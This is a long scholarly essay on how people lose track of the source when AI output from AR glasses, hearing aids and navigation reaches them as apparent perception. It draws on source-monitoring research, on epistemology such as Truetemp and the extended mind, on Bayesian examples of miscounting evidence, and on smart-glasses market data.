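# Losing track of the source when AI output is experienced as direct perception

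## What it means to lose track of the source

Someone reading a chatbot's answer on a screen knows that a machine wrote it. Some devices deliver AI output in a form that is easier to mistake for one's own perception. Augmented reality (AR) glasses add computer-generated labels and objects to the wearer's view of the surroundings. Some hearing aids separate a voice from restaurant noise before the sound reaches the ear, and phones announce each turn of a route. The user may experience the result as something seen, heard or simply obvious, and may fail to notice, remember or allow for the machine's part in it. Psychologists use the term source monitoring for the processes by which people judge where a memory, belief or experience came from. They have studied failures of source monitoring since the early 1980s, mostly with words, pictures and other people as the sources.

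Suppose a man wearing AR glasses is walking down a corridor at a conference. A woman comes towards him, software matches her face to a stored photograph, and the name "Ingrid Holm" appears beside her head. He greets her by name and they talk. A week later he tells a colleague that he spotted Ingrid in the corridor and recognised her at once.

Parts of this case already exist. Android Authority reported that in 2024 two Harvard students used Ray-Ban Meta glasses to match strangers' faces to public data and bring up their names, phone numbers and home addresses. Envision, a company that makes aids for blind people, has helped launch glasses that name people the wearer has already photographed and labelled, according to a news item reposted on techyes. In June 2026, WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* described an unreleased feature called NameTag, which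 would alert the wearer when it matched a face. Meta had not switched the feature on and said it was only exploring the technology, according to Horne (2026) in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*. Meta removed the code a day after the WIRED report, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*.

### Three failures

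The man's story about Ingrid could be false for two reasons, and another kind of mistake could occur even if he told it correctly.

The wearer may never have noticed that the glasses supplied the name. This is hard to imagine with a large floating label, though a busy person can take in a word without noticing where it appears. It is easier to imagine if the glasses only brighten a face or play a soft tone, so that he looks up at the right moment and sees someone he half knows.

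Or he may have known in the corridor that he was reading a label, and forgotten the source during the week. He still remembers the name, the face and the conversation, but not that the name came from a display.

In the remaining case, he remembers that the glasses showed him the name, and he knows that they misname about one person in ten. He still greets the woman as Ingrid, as if the name were certain, and she turns out to be Ingrid's sister. He knows the source but doesn't account for its error rate, so reminding him where the name came from would not help.

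His answers to the question "How did you know her name?" would differ as follows.

| Failure | Answer in the corridor | Answer a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Source not noticed | "I recognised her" | "I recognised her" |
| Source forgotten | "The glasses showed it" | "I recognised her" |
| Source known but not weighed | "The glasses showed it" | "The glasses showed it" |

An experimenter who asks about the source only after a week therefore cannot tell whether people never noticed it or forgot it. Asking about the source at any time also won't identify people who know the source but ignore its error rate. To identify them, the experimenter has to make the device wrong some of the time and watch whether people's behaviour changes.

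The man's faulty memory may do no harm if the name was right, but it causes trouble when he uses it as evidence. Suppose that before the label appeared, the woman was equally likely to be Ingrid or her sister, and that the glasses pick the right sister nine times in ten. The label "Ingrid" makes the odds 9 to 1 that she is Ingrid, or 90 percent. A week later someone doubts his story, so he checks the log on his phone, finds Ingrid's name, and takes it as confirmation of what he remembers seeing for himself. If he assumes his own eyes are as accurate as the glasses and treats the two as independent, he counts the same label twice and puts the odds at 81 to 1, or nearly 99 percent.

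### How people infer a source

The standard account of how people judge where their memories came from is the Source Monitoring Framework, which Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) set out in *Source Monitoring*. Its central claim is that memories aren't labelled with their source, so people infer it from whatever else comes to mind with the memory, and can get it wrong. *Monitoring what is real* (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, 2017) lists the evidence they use: details of place and time, sensory details such as colour or pitch, meaning and feeling, and traces of the mental effort of producing a thought. For example, someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures will probably conclude that they heard it on the radio.

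The framework grew out of earlier work on a narrower problem. In 1981 Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye asked how people tell memories of things they perceived from memories of things they imagined, which they called reality monitoring. They proposed that memories of perceived events tend to have more sensory and spatial detail, while memories of imagined events tend to hold more traces of the work of imagining. But the two kinds of memory overlap in these qualities, so people can mistake something they vividly imagined for something they perceived. Johnson and Mitchell point out in an encyclopedia entry, also titled *Source Monitoring*, that some dreams are more vivid than some waking events.

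People should therefore confuse similar sources more often than dissimilar ones, and experiments support this. Garrison and colleagues describe one in which people heard a speaker say some words and imagined others. They were more likely to claim later that they had heard an imagined word if they had imagined it in the speaker's voice rather than their own. Garrison and colleagues ran a related test with 45 young adults and 288 familiar pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy". Participants heard or read either the whole pair or just "Laurel and", in which case they supplied the second word themselves. They then said the pair aloud or silently. Minutes later, they had to say whether they had been given the second word or had imagined it. They judged the source less accurately when the words came through headphones than when they appeared on a screen, and less accurately after silent speech than after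 speaking aloud. The researchers had expected hearing to be the harder case, because inner speech resembles a heard word more than a written one. This matters for devices that talk, although a laboratory test with word pairs is very different from using a hearing aid in everyday conversation.

Attention at the time also matters. Researchers distinguish memory for an item from memory for its source. *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* gives the example of remembering a dish but not the restaurant, and cites evidence that poor attention during an event damages memory for the source more than it damages recognition of the item. The man in the corridor was walking, smiling and thinking of something to say, so he could easily remember Ingrid's name but forget the label.

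When people can't remember enough detail to identify a source, they guess from what is plausible. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of a reader who decides that a statement must have come from a left-wing newspaper because it fits the paper's politics. Such guesses work well as long as the world matches expectations. A man who has met Ingrid a dozen times will find "I recognised her" a plausible account of how he knew her name, even if his glasses supplied it, because that account would have been correct before he owned them.

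Most of these judgements are quick, but people can also reason more slowly about a source. In Johnson and Mitchell's example, someone who vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party may then recall that Frank was out of town that night. People usually make this effort only when a mistake would have serious consequences, so they are unlikely to make it when greeting someone in a corridor.

The framework also allows for errors that credit the machine instead of the person. Participants in the word-pair study mistook imagined words for presented ones more often than the reverse. One explanation is that people expect to remember producing something themselves, so if they find no trace of effort, they conclude that it came from outside. By that rule, the man should credit the glasses with a name that simply appeared. The rule helps little with familiar faces, though, because recognising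 a friend takes no felt effort either. It should work better with people whose names he would have had to search for. He is therefore probably most inclined to take credit for identifying people he would have recognised anyway, and there the mistake also does him the least harm.

Confidence is a poor guide to where a memory came from. Mitchell and MacPherson (2017), in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Source Memory*, review evidence that true and false memories typically arise through the same mechanisms, and describe how details of a real event can attach to a related one and produce a rich, convincing false memory. In the corridor, the face, the light and the handshake were all real, and their details can attach to a false memory of having recognised the person. Many hearing-aid wearers are old, and Johnson and Mitchell note that older adults have more difficulty with source judgements than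 college-aged adults do, particularly when the sources are similar.

Experiments are needed to show how often people make such errors with virtual objects. For AI text, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) have already tested this directly in *The AI Memory Gap*. They found that people who had used a chatbot were worse at saying, a week later, which ideas and sentences were their own. But the framework deals with judgements of origin, so while it explains well the cases where people forget the source, it only partly explains those where they never noticed it, since they cannot recall a detail that never entered memory. It explains little about people who know the source and trust it too much, which automation researchers describe with a different vocabulary.

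### Trusting a source one knows about

Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in a system matches its reliability. Suppose the glasses name people correctly 95 percent of the time in daylight and 70 percent of the time in a dim bar. A wearer who accepts the names in daylight but asks people in the bar to introduce themselves is well calibrated. A wearer who trusts the glasses 85 percent everywhere may be right on average, but trusts them too little in daylight and too much in the bar.

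Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. A driver who follows a spoken instruction past a closure sign and onto a road closed for repairs has over-relied on the navigation system. The term describes this outcome whatever its cause. The driver may have missed the sign, or may have read it and believed the phone instead.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated cue without checking the evidence behind it. For example, an inspector shows automation bias if their display draws boxes around suspected cracks and they stop looking at the metal outside the boxes. When the boxes are all correct, the habit does no damage, so a researcher who counts only wrong acceptances will miss it. Conversely, a careful inspector can check a doubtful box, find the evidence ambiguous, and still accept a wrong answer.

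Cognitive offloading is the use of an external aid to reduce the mental work of a task. A shopper who saves a list on a phone instead of memorising it is offloading, and usually sensibly. Offloading matters for source monitoring because the work people skip would have left memories of doing it. Someone who finds a café by reading a map remembers working out the route, while someone who follows arrows mostly remembers the streets.

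Losing track of the source gives us reason to expect the three failures, but the failures are weaker evidence that someone has lost track of the source. A person who mistakes a machine's output for their own perception will trust it as much as their own eyes, even though the machine's error rate may be different, so their calibration should suffer. But when people follow wrong cues in an experiment, this demonstrates over-reliance, and all of them may have known exactly where the cues came from. Much of the evidence on AR and navigation is of this kind, so we can learn little from it about source confusion, the attribution of a memory to the wrong source, unless the researchers also asked people where they thought the information came from.

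### Four ways into perception

Explicit advice is a natural comparison. When a passenger says "it's the blue door", the driver hears a statement at a particular moment, in a voice he knows. He can ask how she knows, remember that she was wrong last time, or look at the door and disagree. Advice doesn't guarantee good source memory. *The effect of disagreement on children's source memory performance* points out that someone who expects rain after watching a forecast might have got the belief from seeing the map, from the presenter's word or from their own inference, and that people seem to form most beliefs without tagging them with a source. But advice at least comes from a speaker the listener can remember. When AI output enters perception, the person has less to remember about its source, and how much less depends on how the output enters.

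Some devices, such as AR glasses, add content to what the wearer sees. They can put a name beside a face, a marker on a doorway or a virtual vase on a real table. A label such as "this is Ingrid" or "this is the exit" presents a claim without showing who made it, and it appears where the wearer would look to check. If the label is a world-anchored cue, meaning that it stays in place as the head moves, it also behaves like part of the scene. A wearer can usually tell at the time that a label is artificial. Later, though, the label is one of the things in the remembered corridor, so forgetting the source seems more likely than failing to notice it at the time.

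Other devices filter sound. Noise reduction removes some of it, and speech enhancement separates or rebuilds speech from what is left. A listener who hears a colleague talking rightly takes her to be the speaker. But if the processing turns "fifteen" into "fifty", the listener forms a false belief about what she said, and there is no machine statement to doubt. The listener also can't notice what the device removed. Filtering is the least like advice because it makes no claim of its own. A good filter sounds like ordinary hearing, so keeping the source unnoticed is close to being the design goal.

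Devices can also direct attention, as when an arrow points to a bin on a warehouse shelf, a box surrounds a suspicious patch in a medical image, or a phone announces a left turn. The person sees something real with their own eyes, but the device chooses where they look. That choice also has a less visible effect, because people look less at whatever is unmarked. If an adviser said "there is nothing on the right-hand side", somebody could challenge the claim. Leaving the right-hand side unmarked has much the same effect without anyone making a claim. A spoken turn instruction sounds like advice but is a command, and it leaves unstated the claims it depends on, that the road is open and leads where the driver is going.

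Finally, some devices describe the user's surroundings in words. An app or a pair of glasses for blind users can announce that there is a table ahead with two cups on it and a door to the left. Of the four kinds of device, this is the closest to advice, because its output consists of statements in a recognisable synthetic voice. But people use it differently. A sighted listener can look at the table, while a blind user may have no quick way to check the description and has to act on it while walking. With practice, the user may come to remember the door and not the sentence about it. In the moment, though, the more likely failure is that the user knows the voice is a machine's but moves as if it were never wrong.

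These pairings of route and failure are expectations. A single product can also combine several routes. A hearing aid that favours whoever the wearer is facing both filters the sound and directs attention. The glasses in the corridor add a name, which also draws the man's gaze towards one person in a crowd. The point at which such output starts to feel like perception rather than a message about the world is a separate theoretical question.

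### Devices on sale in late 2026

AI glasses are now a mass product, but most have no display. EssilorLuxottica, which makes Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses with Meta, sold more than seven million pairs in 2025, according to its *Q4/FY 2025 Results* (2026). The research firm Omdia counted 4.2 million pairs shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Over 4 mln AI glasses ship in H1*; Engage's *Meta guida il mercato degli AI glasses* (2026) puts annual growth at 127 percent and Meta's share at 81.3 percent. Counterpoint, a rival firm, put growth at 263 percent, so the two presumably count different products. Counterpoint also found that 96 percent of the glasses had no display, as Horne (2026) reports in *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year*. If that share holds for Omdia's total, only about 170,000 pairs with a display shipped in those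 six months, including the Meta Ray-Ban Display, which EssilorLuxottica (2026) lists in its range. Sales of the Meta glasses grew more slowly in the third quarter than earlier in the year, and Google was due to launch its own Gemini glasses by the end of 2026, according to a Reuters story in KSL's *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*. EssilorLuxottica also sells Nuance Audio, a hearing aid built into spectacle frames, and launched a new version in mid-September, according to its *Chiffre d'affaires T3* (2026). The glasses figures exclude conventional hearing aids, noise-reducing earphones, phone navigation and scene-description apps, which together almost certainly reach far more people.

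## Theory: when a device's output counts as something perceived

### From sensation to object

Distal attribution means locating the cause of a sensation out in space, away from the body part that senses it. Someone who taps a kerb with a cane feels the kerb at the cane's tip, although only the handle touches the hand. Electronic devices for blind people let researchers produce the same effect.

The best-known work is Paul Bach-y-Rita's, from the 1970s. Blind participants wore a camera on the head or shoulder, and its image controlled a grid of vibrators on the back, belly or thigh. Wheeler (2018) reports in *The reappearing tool* that participants who could move the camera themselves soon learned to judge the number, size and position of objects in front of them, and could reach out and pick them up. They also stopped noticing the vibrations. Some could feel the vibrations again with effort,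 but then they no longer perceived the objects.

People seem to learn to use a device well before its output feels like part of the world. Most people who use devices that turn images into touch can walk around and avoid obstacles within an hour or two, according to *Reading the World through the Skin and Ears*. But *The Unfolding Space Glove* notes that Bach-y-Rita's early participants trained for 20 to 40 hours, and one of them for 150. The glove tested in that paper signals the layout of a space through vibrations on the hand. People who wore it for two hours did not report perceiving objects at a distance instead of vibrations, though they had begun to locate things in a similar way.

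Distal attribution doesn't require ignorance of the device either, and *The co-constitution of the self and the world* suggests that knowing about it may even help. Participants who aren't told how the equipment works, or that the source of the signals is some way off, may not get the sense of agency that normally goes with using it. Bach-y-Rita's participants knew they had a camera strapped to them, even though their equipment was a transparent device, meaning one that its user attends through and not to. If asked how they knew there was a cup on the table, they would presumably have mentioned the camera.

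The vibrators passed on a crude picture, and the participant worked out that it showed a cup. AI glasses that recognize faces instead identify the person and show the wearer a name. This difference matters for trust because a wrong name still appears in clear type, whereas the confusing pattern from a poor camera may put the user on guard.

Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, uses distal attribution to distinguish devices that annotate a person's view from devices that augment the person's reality. People watching a film projected on a wall don't conclude that the room it shows is behind the wall. Rosenberg puts today's smart glasses in the same class as the film. In what he calls true augmented reality, the viewer's mental model of the surroundings includes the virtual object as something in the room.

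On this account, consistency matters much more than picture quality. Furniture in a dark room looks vague but still seems real, unless someone's leg goes through a table. A virtual book that sinks into a real desk fails in the same way. In work at the US Air Force Research Laboratory between 1991 and 1994, a delay of only 70 milliseconds between sight, sound and touch could stop people from accepting virtual objects as part of a real environment. A blurry virtual vase that stays in place and casts a shadow should therefore be more convincing than a photographic one that lags behind the viewer's head. Rosenberg thinks that the Apple Vision Pro and Meta Quest 3 headsets already meet this standard. He points to their sensors, tracking and low delay, which are good evidence that the conditions hold but weaker evidence that wearers mistake anything for real.

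The distinction doesn't settle what happens with a name label. A wearer who knows that the label is an annotation may still take its content, that this woman is Anna, for something they saw. People treat ordinary signs in much the same way, and someone who reads "Exit" over a door is soon thinking about the door. Wheeler suggests that people could act on information from a head-mounted display so smoothly that they wouldn't notice where it came from. This is a reasonable guess, but he offers no experiment to support it. Bach-y-Rita's work doesn't support it either, because it shows that a device's output can come to feel like the world, not that people forget the device or trust it too much.

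### The reality threshold

People also have to judge during an experience whether they are perceiving or imagining something. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* calls this reality testing and distinguishes it from the reality monitoring of memories, which the Source Monitoring Framework mainly covers.

In 1910 Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects on a wall while she secretly projected faint pictures of the same objects onto it. All of them mistook the pictures for their own imagination. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, ran a modern version online. Participants looked at flickering visual noise, imagined a pattern of tilted stripes, and rated how vivid it was. On the last of ten trials, a real pattern faded in until it was barely visible, tilted either the same way as the imagined one or at right angles to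 it. The researchers then asked whether a real pattern had been on the screen. They asked each person only once, because people who know that real patterns may appear start looking for them.

Of the 272 people analysed, 41 percent judged the pattern real when it matched what they were imagining, against 25 percent when it did not. Those who judged a matching pattern real also rated their imagery on that trial as more vivid, at 3.1 against 2.2 on a five-point scale. If people discounted whatever they were deliberately imagining, as Perky's result suggests, a match should have made them less likely to call the pattern real. In a second experiment, 339 people saw only noise on the last trial. About 40 still reported a pattern, and they too had more vivid imagery than the others.

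Dijkstra and Fleming explain this with a sum. Let V be the strength of the imagined signal, X the strength of the signal from the eyes, and α the weight that X receives. The person has access only to the total and judges the experience real if

V + αX > T

where T is the reality threshold. Suppose that T is 2.5 and α is 1. Imagery of strength 1.8 falls short on its own, and so does a faint picture of strength 1.0, but together they come to 2.8 and the person reports a real pattern. Brain scans of 35 people gave modest support. The same frontal areas tracked the vividness of imagined pictures and the visibility of real ones, but a classifier trained on one kind of rating predicted the other only 52 or 53 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50.

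The model builds on *Mistaking imagination for reality* (Dijkstra, Mazor and colleagues, 2021), which found that imagining a pattern made people more likely to report that same pattern, whatever they expected to see. Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024) later measured confidence to test whether people have any insight into these mistakes. As their paper's title states, *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*.

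Vividness can't be the only factor, though. The review *Imagery* points out that people can vividly imagine impossible objects, and can sometimes summon or move an image at will, which they can't do with a real chair. It therefore uses "strength" for a mixture that includes vividness, plausibility and lack of control. A virtual vase would score well on this broader measure too, since the viewer can't make it disappear at will.

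Dijkstra and Fleming conclude that virtual signals will become indistinguishable from reality if they are strong or detailed enough, and they mention virtual reality as a likely case. This follows from the model, but their experiments used faint stripes on ordinary screens. The argument also has a gap when applied to AR, because the threshold separates imagined signals from external ones, and light from a headset is external. A wearer who decides that the vase is not just imagined is right. No term in the sum represents who or what produced the light, so the model can explain why a bright, steady image raises no doubt, but not when people will attribute it to a machine. To do that, they need other evidence, such as a lag when they turn their head or the knowledge that they are wearing a headset.

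That knowledge may not change how the vase looks. Dijkstra and Fleming allow that knowing something to be real may differ from experiencing it as real, and in a lucid dream people know that what they see is unreal but still experience it as real. A wearer could likewise know that the vase is virtual and still step around it, so the step wouldn't show that they had lost track of the source.

The threshold may also change with circumstances. Perky's participants had little reason to suspect a hidden projector, which could be why they thought they had imagined the images. People surrounded by screens may be more willing to accept a faint image as real. Years of wearing AR glasses might make people quicker to suspect that an object is virtual, even when it is really there. The model doesn't predict how large such a change would be.

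### Perception, testimony and instruments

Suppose the wearer comes to believe, without thinking about it, that the woman is Anna. Whether he is entitled to this belief depends partly on what kind of belief it is.

If he recognised her himself, his belief is perceptual. Philosophers usually allow people to trust their senses by default, since nobody could check their eyesight without using one of their senses. Ernest Sosa contrasts this with instruments, which people need a reason to trust. A driver normally gets that reason by using the fuel gauge and not running out of petrol. After enough correct readings, the driver takes the gauge's reliability for granted.

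If a friend whispers "that's Anna", the hearer's belief rests on testimony. Goldberg (2022), in *Testimonial reliance*, argues that theories that look only at the individual hearer miss some features of relying on a speaker. Unlike a gauge, a speaker is responsible for what she says. If she was careless, the hearer can blame her, and she knows this when she speaks.

*Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (2024) proposes a new class, technology-based beliefs, for those acquired from chatbots, arguing that they are neither testimony-based nor instrument-based. Freiman (2024) suggests the term "AI-testimony" for output that meets three conditions: it states something, no other human is directly involved in producing and delivering it, and the person receiving it experiences it as similar to a human's statement.

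A spoken description of a room for a blind user could meet all of these conditions. A name label states something without a human's involvement, but it feels more like a sign than like someone talking. Speech enhancement fails more of the conditions, since it makes no statement and the person speaking is directly involved. When it garbles a number, the listener's belief rests on the speaker's word, his own hearing and an instrument, and he will probably blame the speaker or his ears.

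*Taking It Not at Face Value* (2024) proposes a classification of chatbot beliefs that doesn't start from the properties of the AI. Wearables seem to need a similar classification, because a cautious wearer can treat a label as an instrument reading while a hurried one treats the same label as something they saw. The hurried wearer trusts the label by default, as people trust their eyes, perhaps before the glasses have proved reliable. Yet relying on a label without thinking isn't always a fault. On Sosa's account, people rely this way on a gauge that has served them well, and they would get little use out of it otherwise.

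### The case of Mr Truetemp

In his 1990 book *Theory of Knowledge*, Keith Lehrer imagined Mr Truetemp, a man who doesn't know that a surgeon has put a tiny thermometer and computer in his head. *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* quotes the story in full. The device makes Truetemp think of the current temperature, and it is very accurate. He is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, but he accepts the thoughts and never checks them against a thermometer. One day he thinks that it is 104 degrees, and it is. The question is whether he knows that it is.

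Lehrer says that Truetemp surely doesn't know the temperature, because he has no idea whether his thoughts about it are reliable. This is the internalist view, which holds that knowledge requires a reason available to the believer. Process reliabilists, such as Alvin Goldman, hold instead that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Truetemp's implant is such a process, so a consistent reliabilist has to accept that he knows the temperature, though many readers feel that something is missing.

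*On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* argues that intellectual virtue is what Truetemp lacks, in either of two senses. The first is skill, which an archer gains through practice, and Truetemp never practised telling the temperature. He also shows no curiosity about his odd thoughts and takes no care to check them, although the paper blames this on the surgery rather than on him.

In *Reliabilism, truetemp and new perceptual faculties* (2004), James Beebe objects that the Truetemp story leaves out too much. Real people who gain a new perceptual faculty adapt to it slowly and with difficulty. To give Truetemp accurate temperature beliefs straight away, the surgeon would have had to do much more than implant a device under his scalp. Beebe finds that once readers understand this, they no longer think Truetemp's beliefs are unjustified.

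Beebe's objection works well for tactile vision and less well for AI glasses. People who spend 30 hours learning to see with their backs find out what the signals mean, and where they are misleading, by reaching for things and missing. Name labels on AI glasses are in plain English, so a new owner can understand them on the first day without knowing how often they are wrong. In that respect, the owner is closer to Truetemp than Bach-y-Rita's participants were, despite having bought the device and put it on.

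Sosa's distinction between animal and reflective knowledge, explained in UC Davis' *Lecture Notes, Lehrer's Theory of Knowledge, Chapter 7*, makes it possible to accept both verdicts. Animal knowledge requires only a reliable connection with the truth, while reflective knowledge also requires some perspective on that connection. Truetemp could have animal knowledge without reflective knowledge. For the man with the glasses, animal knowledge is enough to greet Anna, but if a police officer asks whether he is sure it was Anna, he needs to know how he knew.

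Lehrer's story is an extreme case of not noticing the source. Most real users know that they have a device, though a hearing-aid wearer may not know which sounds it has altered. The wearer who later forgets that a label identified Anna has a ready but false explanation, that he recognised her himself. In some ways this leaves him worse off than Truetemp, who is at least puzzled.

An internalist shouldn't require people to remember the source of everything they know. Most people have forgotten where they learned that Lima is the capital of Peru, and it would be strange to say that they no longer know it. But someone who has forgotten a source can say "I read it somewhere" and be suitably modest about the claim, whereas someone who misremembers the source will judge the claim by the wrong error rate.

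### The dispute over transparent devices

Some philosophers think a good device should disappear from its user's attention. In an example from Andy Clark and David Chalmers, a man called Otto has a poor memory and relies on a notebook, which he trusts and always carries, to recall where the museum is. Clark and Chalmers argue that if the notebook does for him what memory does for other people, it is arbitrary to exclude it from his mind because it is outside his skull. Wheeler quotes Carter, Clark and Palermos, who say that tools of this kind should bypass slow, deliberate attention, without the user having to check them each time.

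Duncan Pritchard adds that a person's knowledge has to come from their own cognitive ability, but he sees no reason why that ability couldn't include a device. The device must be reliable and properly integrated with the rest of the person's thinking, so that the person deserves some of the credit for being right.

The best example in support of this view is probably someone who can't recognise faces. Suppose a woman with this condition has worn glasses that identify people by name for five years. She has learned that they do badly in dim light and confuse sisters, and in those cases she asks who the person is. One afternoon she looks up and sees that Anna has come in. Her neighbour sees it too, using a part of his brain that he has never thought about and couldn't describe. It would be very odd to say that he knows who has arrived and she doesn't.

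Carter and Kallestrup, in *Varieties of Cognitive Integration*, describe critics' fear that this would lead to an "explosion of knowledge", in which people count as knowing whatever their devices hold. A strict requirement of integration would prevent most of this. A review of *Extended Epistemology* also sets out a problem of circularity. Otto can't use the notebook to confirm that the notebook is reliable, and his own memory is too poor to confirm it either. But most theories of knowledge have trouble with circularity, and people can't confirm that their eyesight is reliable without looking at something.

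The example of the woman with the glasses is convincing in large part because she knows a great deal about her source. It supports relying on devices but gives no reason to forget them. Philosophers also disagree about whether a device has to be transparent before it can become part of the mind. Smart, Andrada and Clowes deny this in *Phenomenal Transparency and the Extended Mind*. If they are right, the glasses could be part of her mind even if she saw every label as a label.

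Wheeler accepts much of the case for extended minds but thinks that transparency is dangerous when the tool contains AI, because neural networks can classify things differently from people. His example, from 2013, is a network that had learned to recognise cars but failed on pictures of cars with changes too small for a person to see. AI has changed since then, but his argument requires only that a system sometimes classifies things in a way its user wouldn't. If such a system classifies the people around its wearer and shows the results on a display the wearer no longer notices, its categories may guide how the wearer treats others, and nothing will prompt the wearer to object. Worse, if the device has become part of the wearer's mind, the classifications are the wearer's own, and the wearer may be to blame for them.

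In *Varieties of Transparency*, Andrada, Clowes and Smart distinguish two kinds of transparency. A device has transparency-in-use when people using it focus on their task rather than on the device. It has reflective transparency when they can find out how it works, what data it uses or how it affects them. A product may have a lot of one and little of the other. Their example is Facebook's Edgerank algorithm, which picked the posts that users saw but gave them little chance to inspect or adjust its choices. Designers may hide how a system works to protect a commercial advantage or to steer its users.

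This objection is stronger than one about accuracy, because a device can steer its wearer without making any errors. Suppose a pair of glasses labels only the restaurants that pay for it, and every name, opening time and rating it shows is correct. The wearer walks past ten restaurants and notices only the three with labels. If he remembers the labels, he may wonder who chose them, but he won't if he remembers only that those places caught his eye. Rosenberg describes a bolder version, in which a sports fan sees a computer-generated passer-by in his team's shirt advertising a bar a few blocks ahead.

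Andrada and colleagues accept that devices should sometimes be inconspicuous. A navigation app that interrupted drivers with explanations could cause a fatal crash, so they suggest keeping it unobtrusive on the road and open to inspection while the user plans a route. Whether such designs work is a separate question.

A reliabilist can reply that all of this holds devices to a standard that eyes and ears don't meet. People don't observe their own visual system at work. Rosenberg himself describes ordinary perception as a model the brain builds from indirect signals and sometimes gets wrong. When he sits in a car wash and the rollers move past the windows, he feels the car moving, though he knows it is parked. If people can gain knowledge through this hidden processing, hidden processing is no objection to glasses. Only their reliability matters, and good glasses might be more reliable than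 the wearer's eyes.

This reply seems right about a device that never changes. If a pair of glasses had the same error rate every day and in every setting, a wearer who was used to it could forget about the glasses and lose very little. A cane is nearly that constant, but software's error rate varies over time and between settings.

Suppose that for 100 days the glasses show a name only when the match is very good, and 95 percent of the names are right. Then an overnight update makes them label more faces, and only 75 percent are right. The labels look the same as before. Five days later the wearer reads "Anna". A reliabilist can reasonably say that the wearer's beliefs are now less justified, whether or not he has noticed the change. But that verdict depends on which process the reliabilist is assessing. If it is reading names off these glasses, and the wearer reads the same number every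 day, about 94 percent of the names over the whole period are still right. If it is reading names since the update, the figure is 75 percent. Neither figure helps the wearer, who will go on as before unless he knows both that the glasses supply the names and that something about them has changed.

Eyes become less reliable too, at dusk or after a few drinks. People generally get some warning because things look dim or blurred, and they have learned over a lifetime how far to trust what they see in those conditions. An update to a device gives the wearer's senses no such warning. Neither does switching a hearing aid to a stronger setting, if the voice sounds clearer but more of the words are wrong. So whether a belief is well founded today may depend only on how reliable its source is, but people also need to know what the source is to notice when it stops being reliable.

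### What the wrong source does to the odds

A numerical example shows how much mistaking the source can matter. Suppose a woman walks into a dim bar, and before any label appears there is a 20 percent chance she is Anna. The glasses label her "Anna" with 90 percent probability if she is Anna and 10 percent probability if she isn't.

In 1,000 such encounters, she is Anna 200 times, and the label appears in 180 of them. It also appears in 80 of the 800 encounters where she is someone else. The label is therefore right 180 times out of 260, or 69 percent of the time. Equivalently, the wearer starts with odds of 1 to 4 that she is Anna. The label is nine times as likely if she is, so the wearer multiplies the odds by 9 and gets 9 to 4.

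Suppose that a week later he remembers the event as his own sighting. He thinks he would have recognised Anna 99 percent of the time and mistaken a stranger for her only 1 percent of the time. He therefore multiplies by 99 instead of 9 and gets odds of 99 to 4, or 96 percent. His chance of being wrong is still 31 percent, but he believes it is 4 percent. If he needs to be at least 90 percent certain before acting, for example before handing over a parcel that belongs to Anna, the confusion about the source changes what he does.

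Source confusion can also make someone trust a fairly good label too little. A man who is bad with faces might give himself a hit rate of 80 percent and a false alarm rate of 20 percent. If he took the label for his own sighting, he would multiply the odds by only 4 and arrive at 50 percent. Whether source confusion makes a person trust the label too much or too little depends on whether he rates his own recognition as more or less accurate than the device's.

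Suppose a friend beside him is wearing the same kind of glasses and also sees the label "Anna". If the two pairs made their mistakes independently, the two labels would multiply the odds by 9 twice, giving 81 to 4, or 95 percent. But if both pairs run the same software on the same stored photographs and always make the same mistakes, the friend's label was certain to appear once his had. That label therefore adds no evidence, and the probability is still 69 percent.

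| How someone treats the evidence | Multiply the odds by | Chance that she is Anna |
|---|---|---|
| One label from the glasses | 9 | 69% |
| One label, remembered as a sighting | 99 | 96% |
| Two labels, treated as independent | 81 | 95% |
| Two labels that share every error | 9 | 69% |

Real systems would probably fall somewhere in between, since two wearers stand in different places and get different views. If the friend's glasses repeat the first result half the time and make an independent match the other half, there is about an 80 percent chance that she is Anna.

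Human witnesses can also share an error, for example if both have seen the same misleading photograph, but popular glasses could give the same error to thousands of strangers. If the two friends remember that the name came from their glasses, anyone who hears the story can ask whether they use the same system. But if each of them just says "I saw Anna", a listener who thinks an eyewitness would say this with 99 percent probability if it were true and 1 percent if it were false will multiply the odds by 99 for each friend and become more than 99.9 percent sure.

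## Memory experiments with virtual and real objects

Someone who remembers a label his glasses displayed as something he saw for himself has forgotten where the information came from. Researchers have mostly studied a simpler mistake, remembering a virtual object as real or a real object as virtual. They used objects such as toy animals, office supplies and beach gear, and no AI told the participants anything about them. The experiments show how well people remember whether something was on a display when a mistake would matter little.

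### How the experiments work

Petiot, Sauzéon and Dragicevic (2025) reviewed five of these experiments in *Using Visual Cues to Prevent Memory Confusion* and found that all of them had two steps. Participants first look at a mixture of real and virtual objects. After a delay of a few moments to two weeks, they take a memory test in which they pick out the objects they saw earlier and say whether each was real or virtual. The experimenter usually adds some new objects to the test to catch people who claim to recognise everything.

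Someone who recognises a stapler but has no idea which form it took can only guess between two answers, and will be wrong about half the time. An error rate of 50 percent therefore means that people remember nothing about the source. If they remember the source of a share *m* of the objects and guess evenly about the rest, then

error rate = (1 − *m*) / 2

By this formula, people with an error rate of 40 percent remember the source of only one object in five, even though they answer correctly for three in five. People with an error rate of 10 percent remember it for four in five.

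### Error rates in virtual reality

The psychologist Hunter Hoffman and his colleagues began this work in 1995 with virtual reality (VR), in which a headset replaces the wearer's whole view with a computer-generated one. *Virtual Reality Monitoring* (Hoffman, Garcia-Palacios and colleagues, 2001) proposed using memory errors as a kind of Turing test for virtual worlds. By this test, a virtual world is more convincing the harder people find it to say later whether a memory came from that world or the real one.

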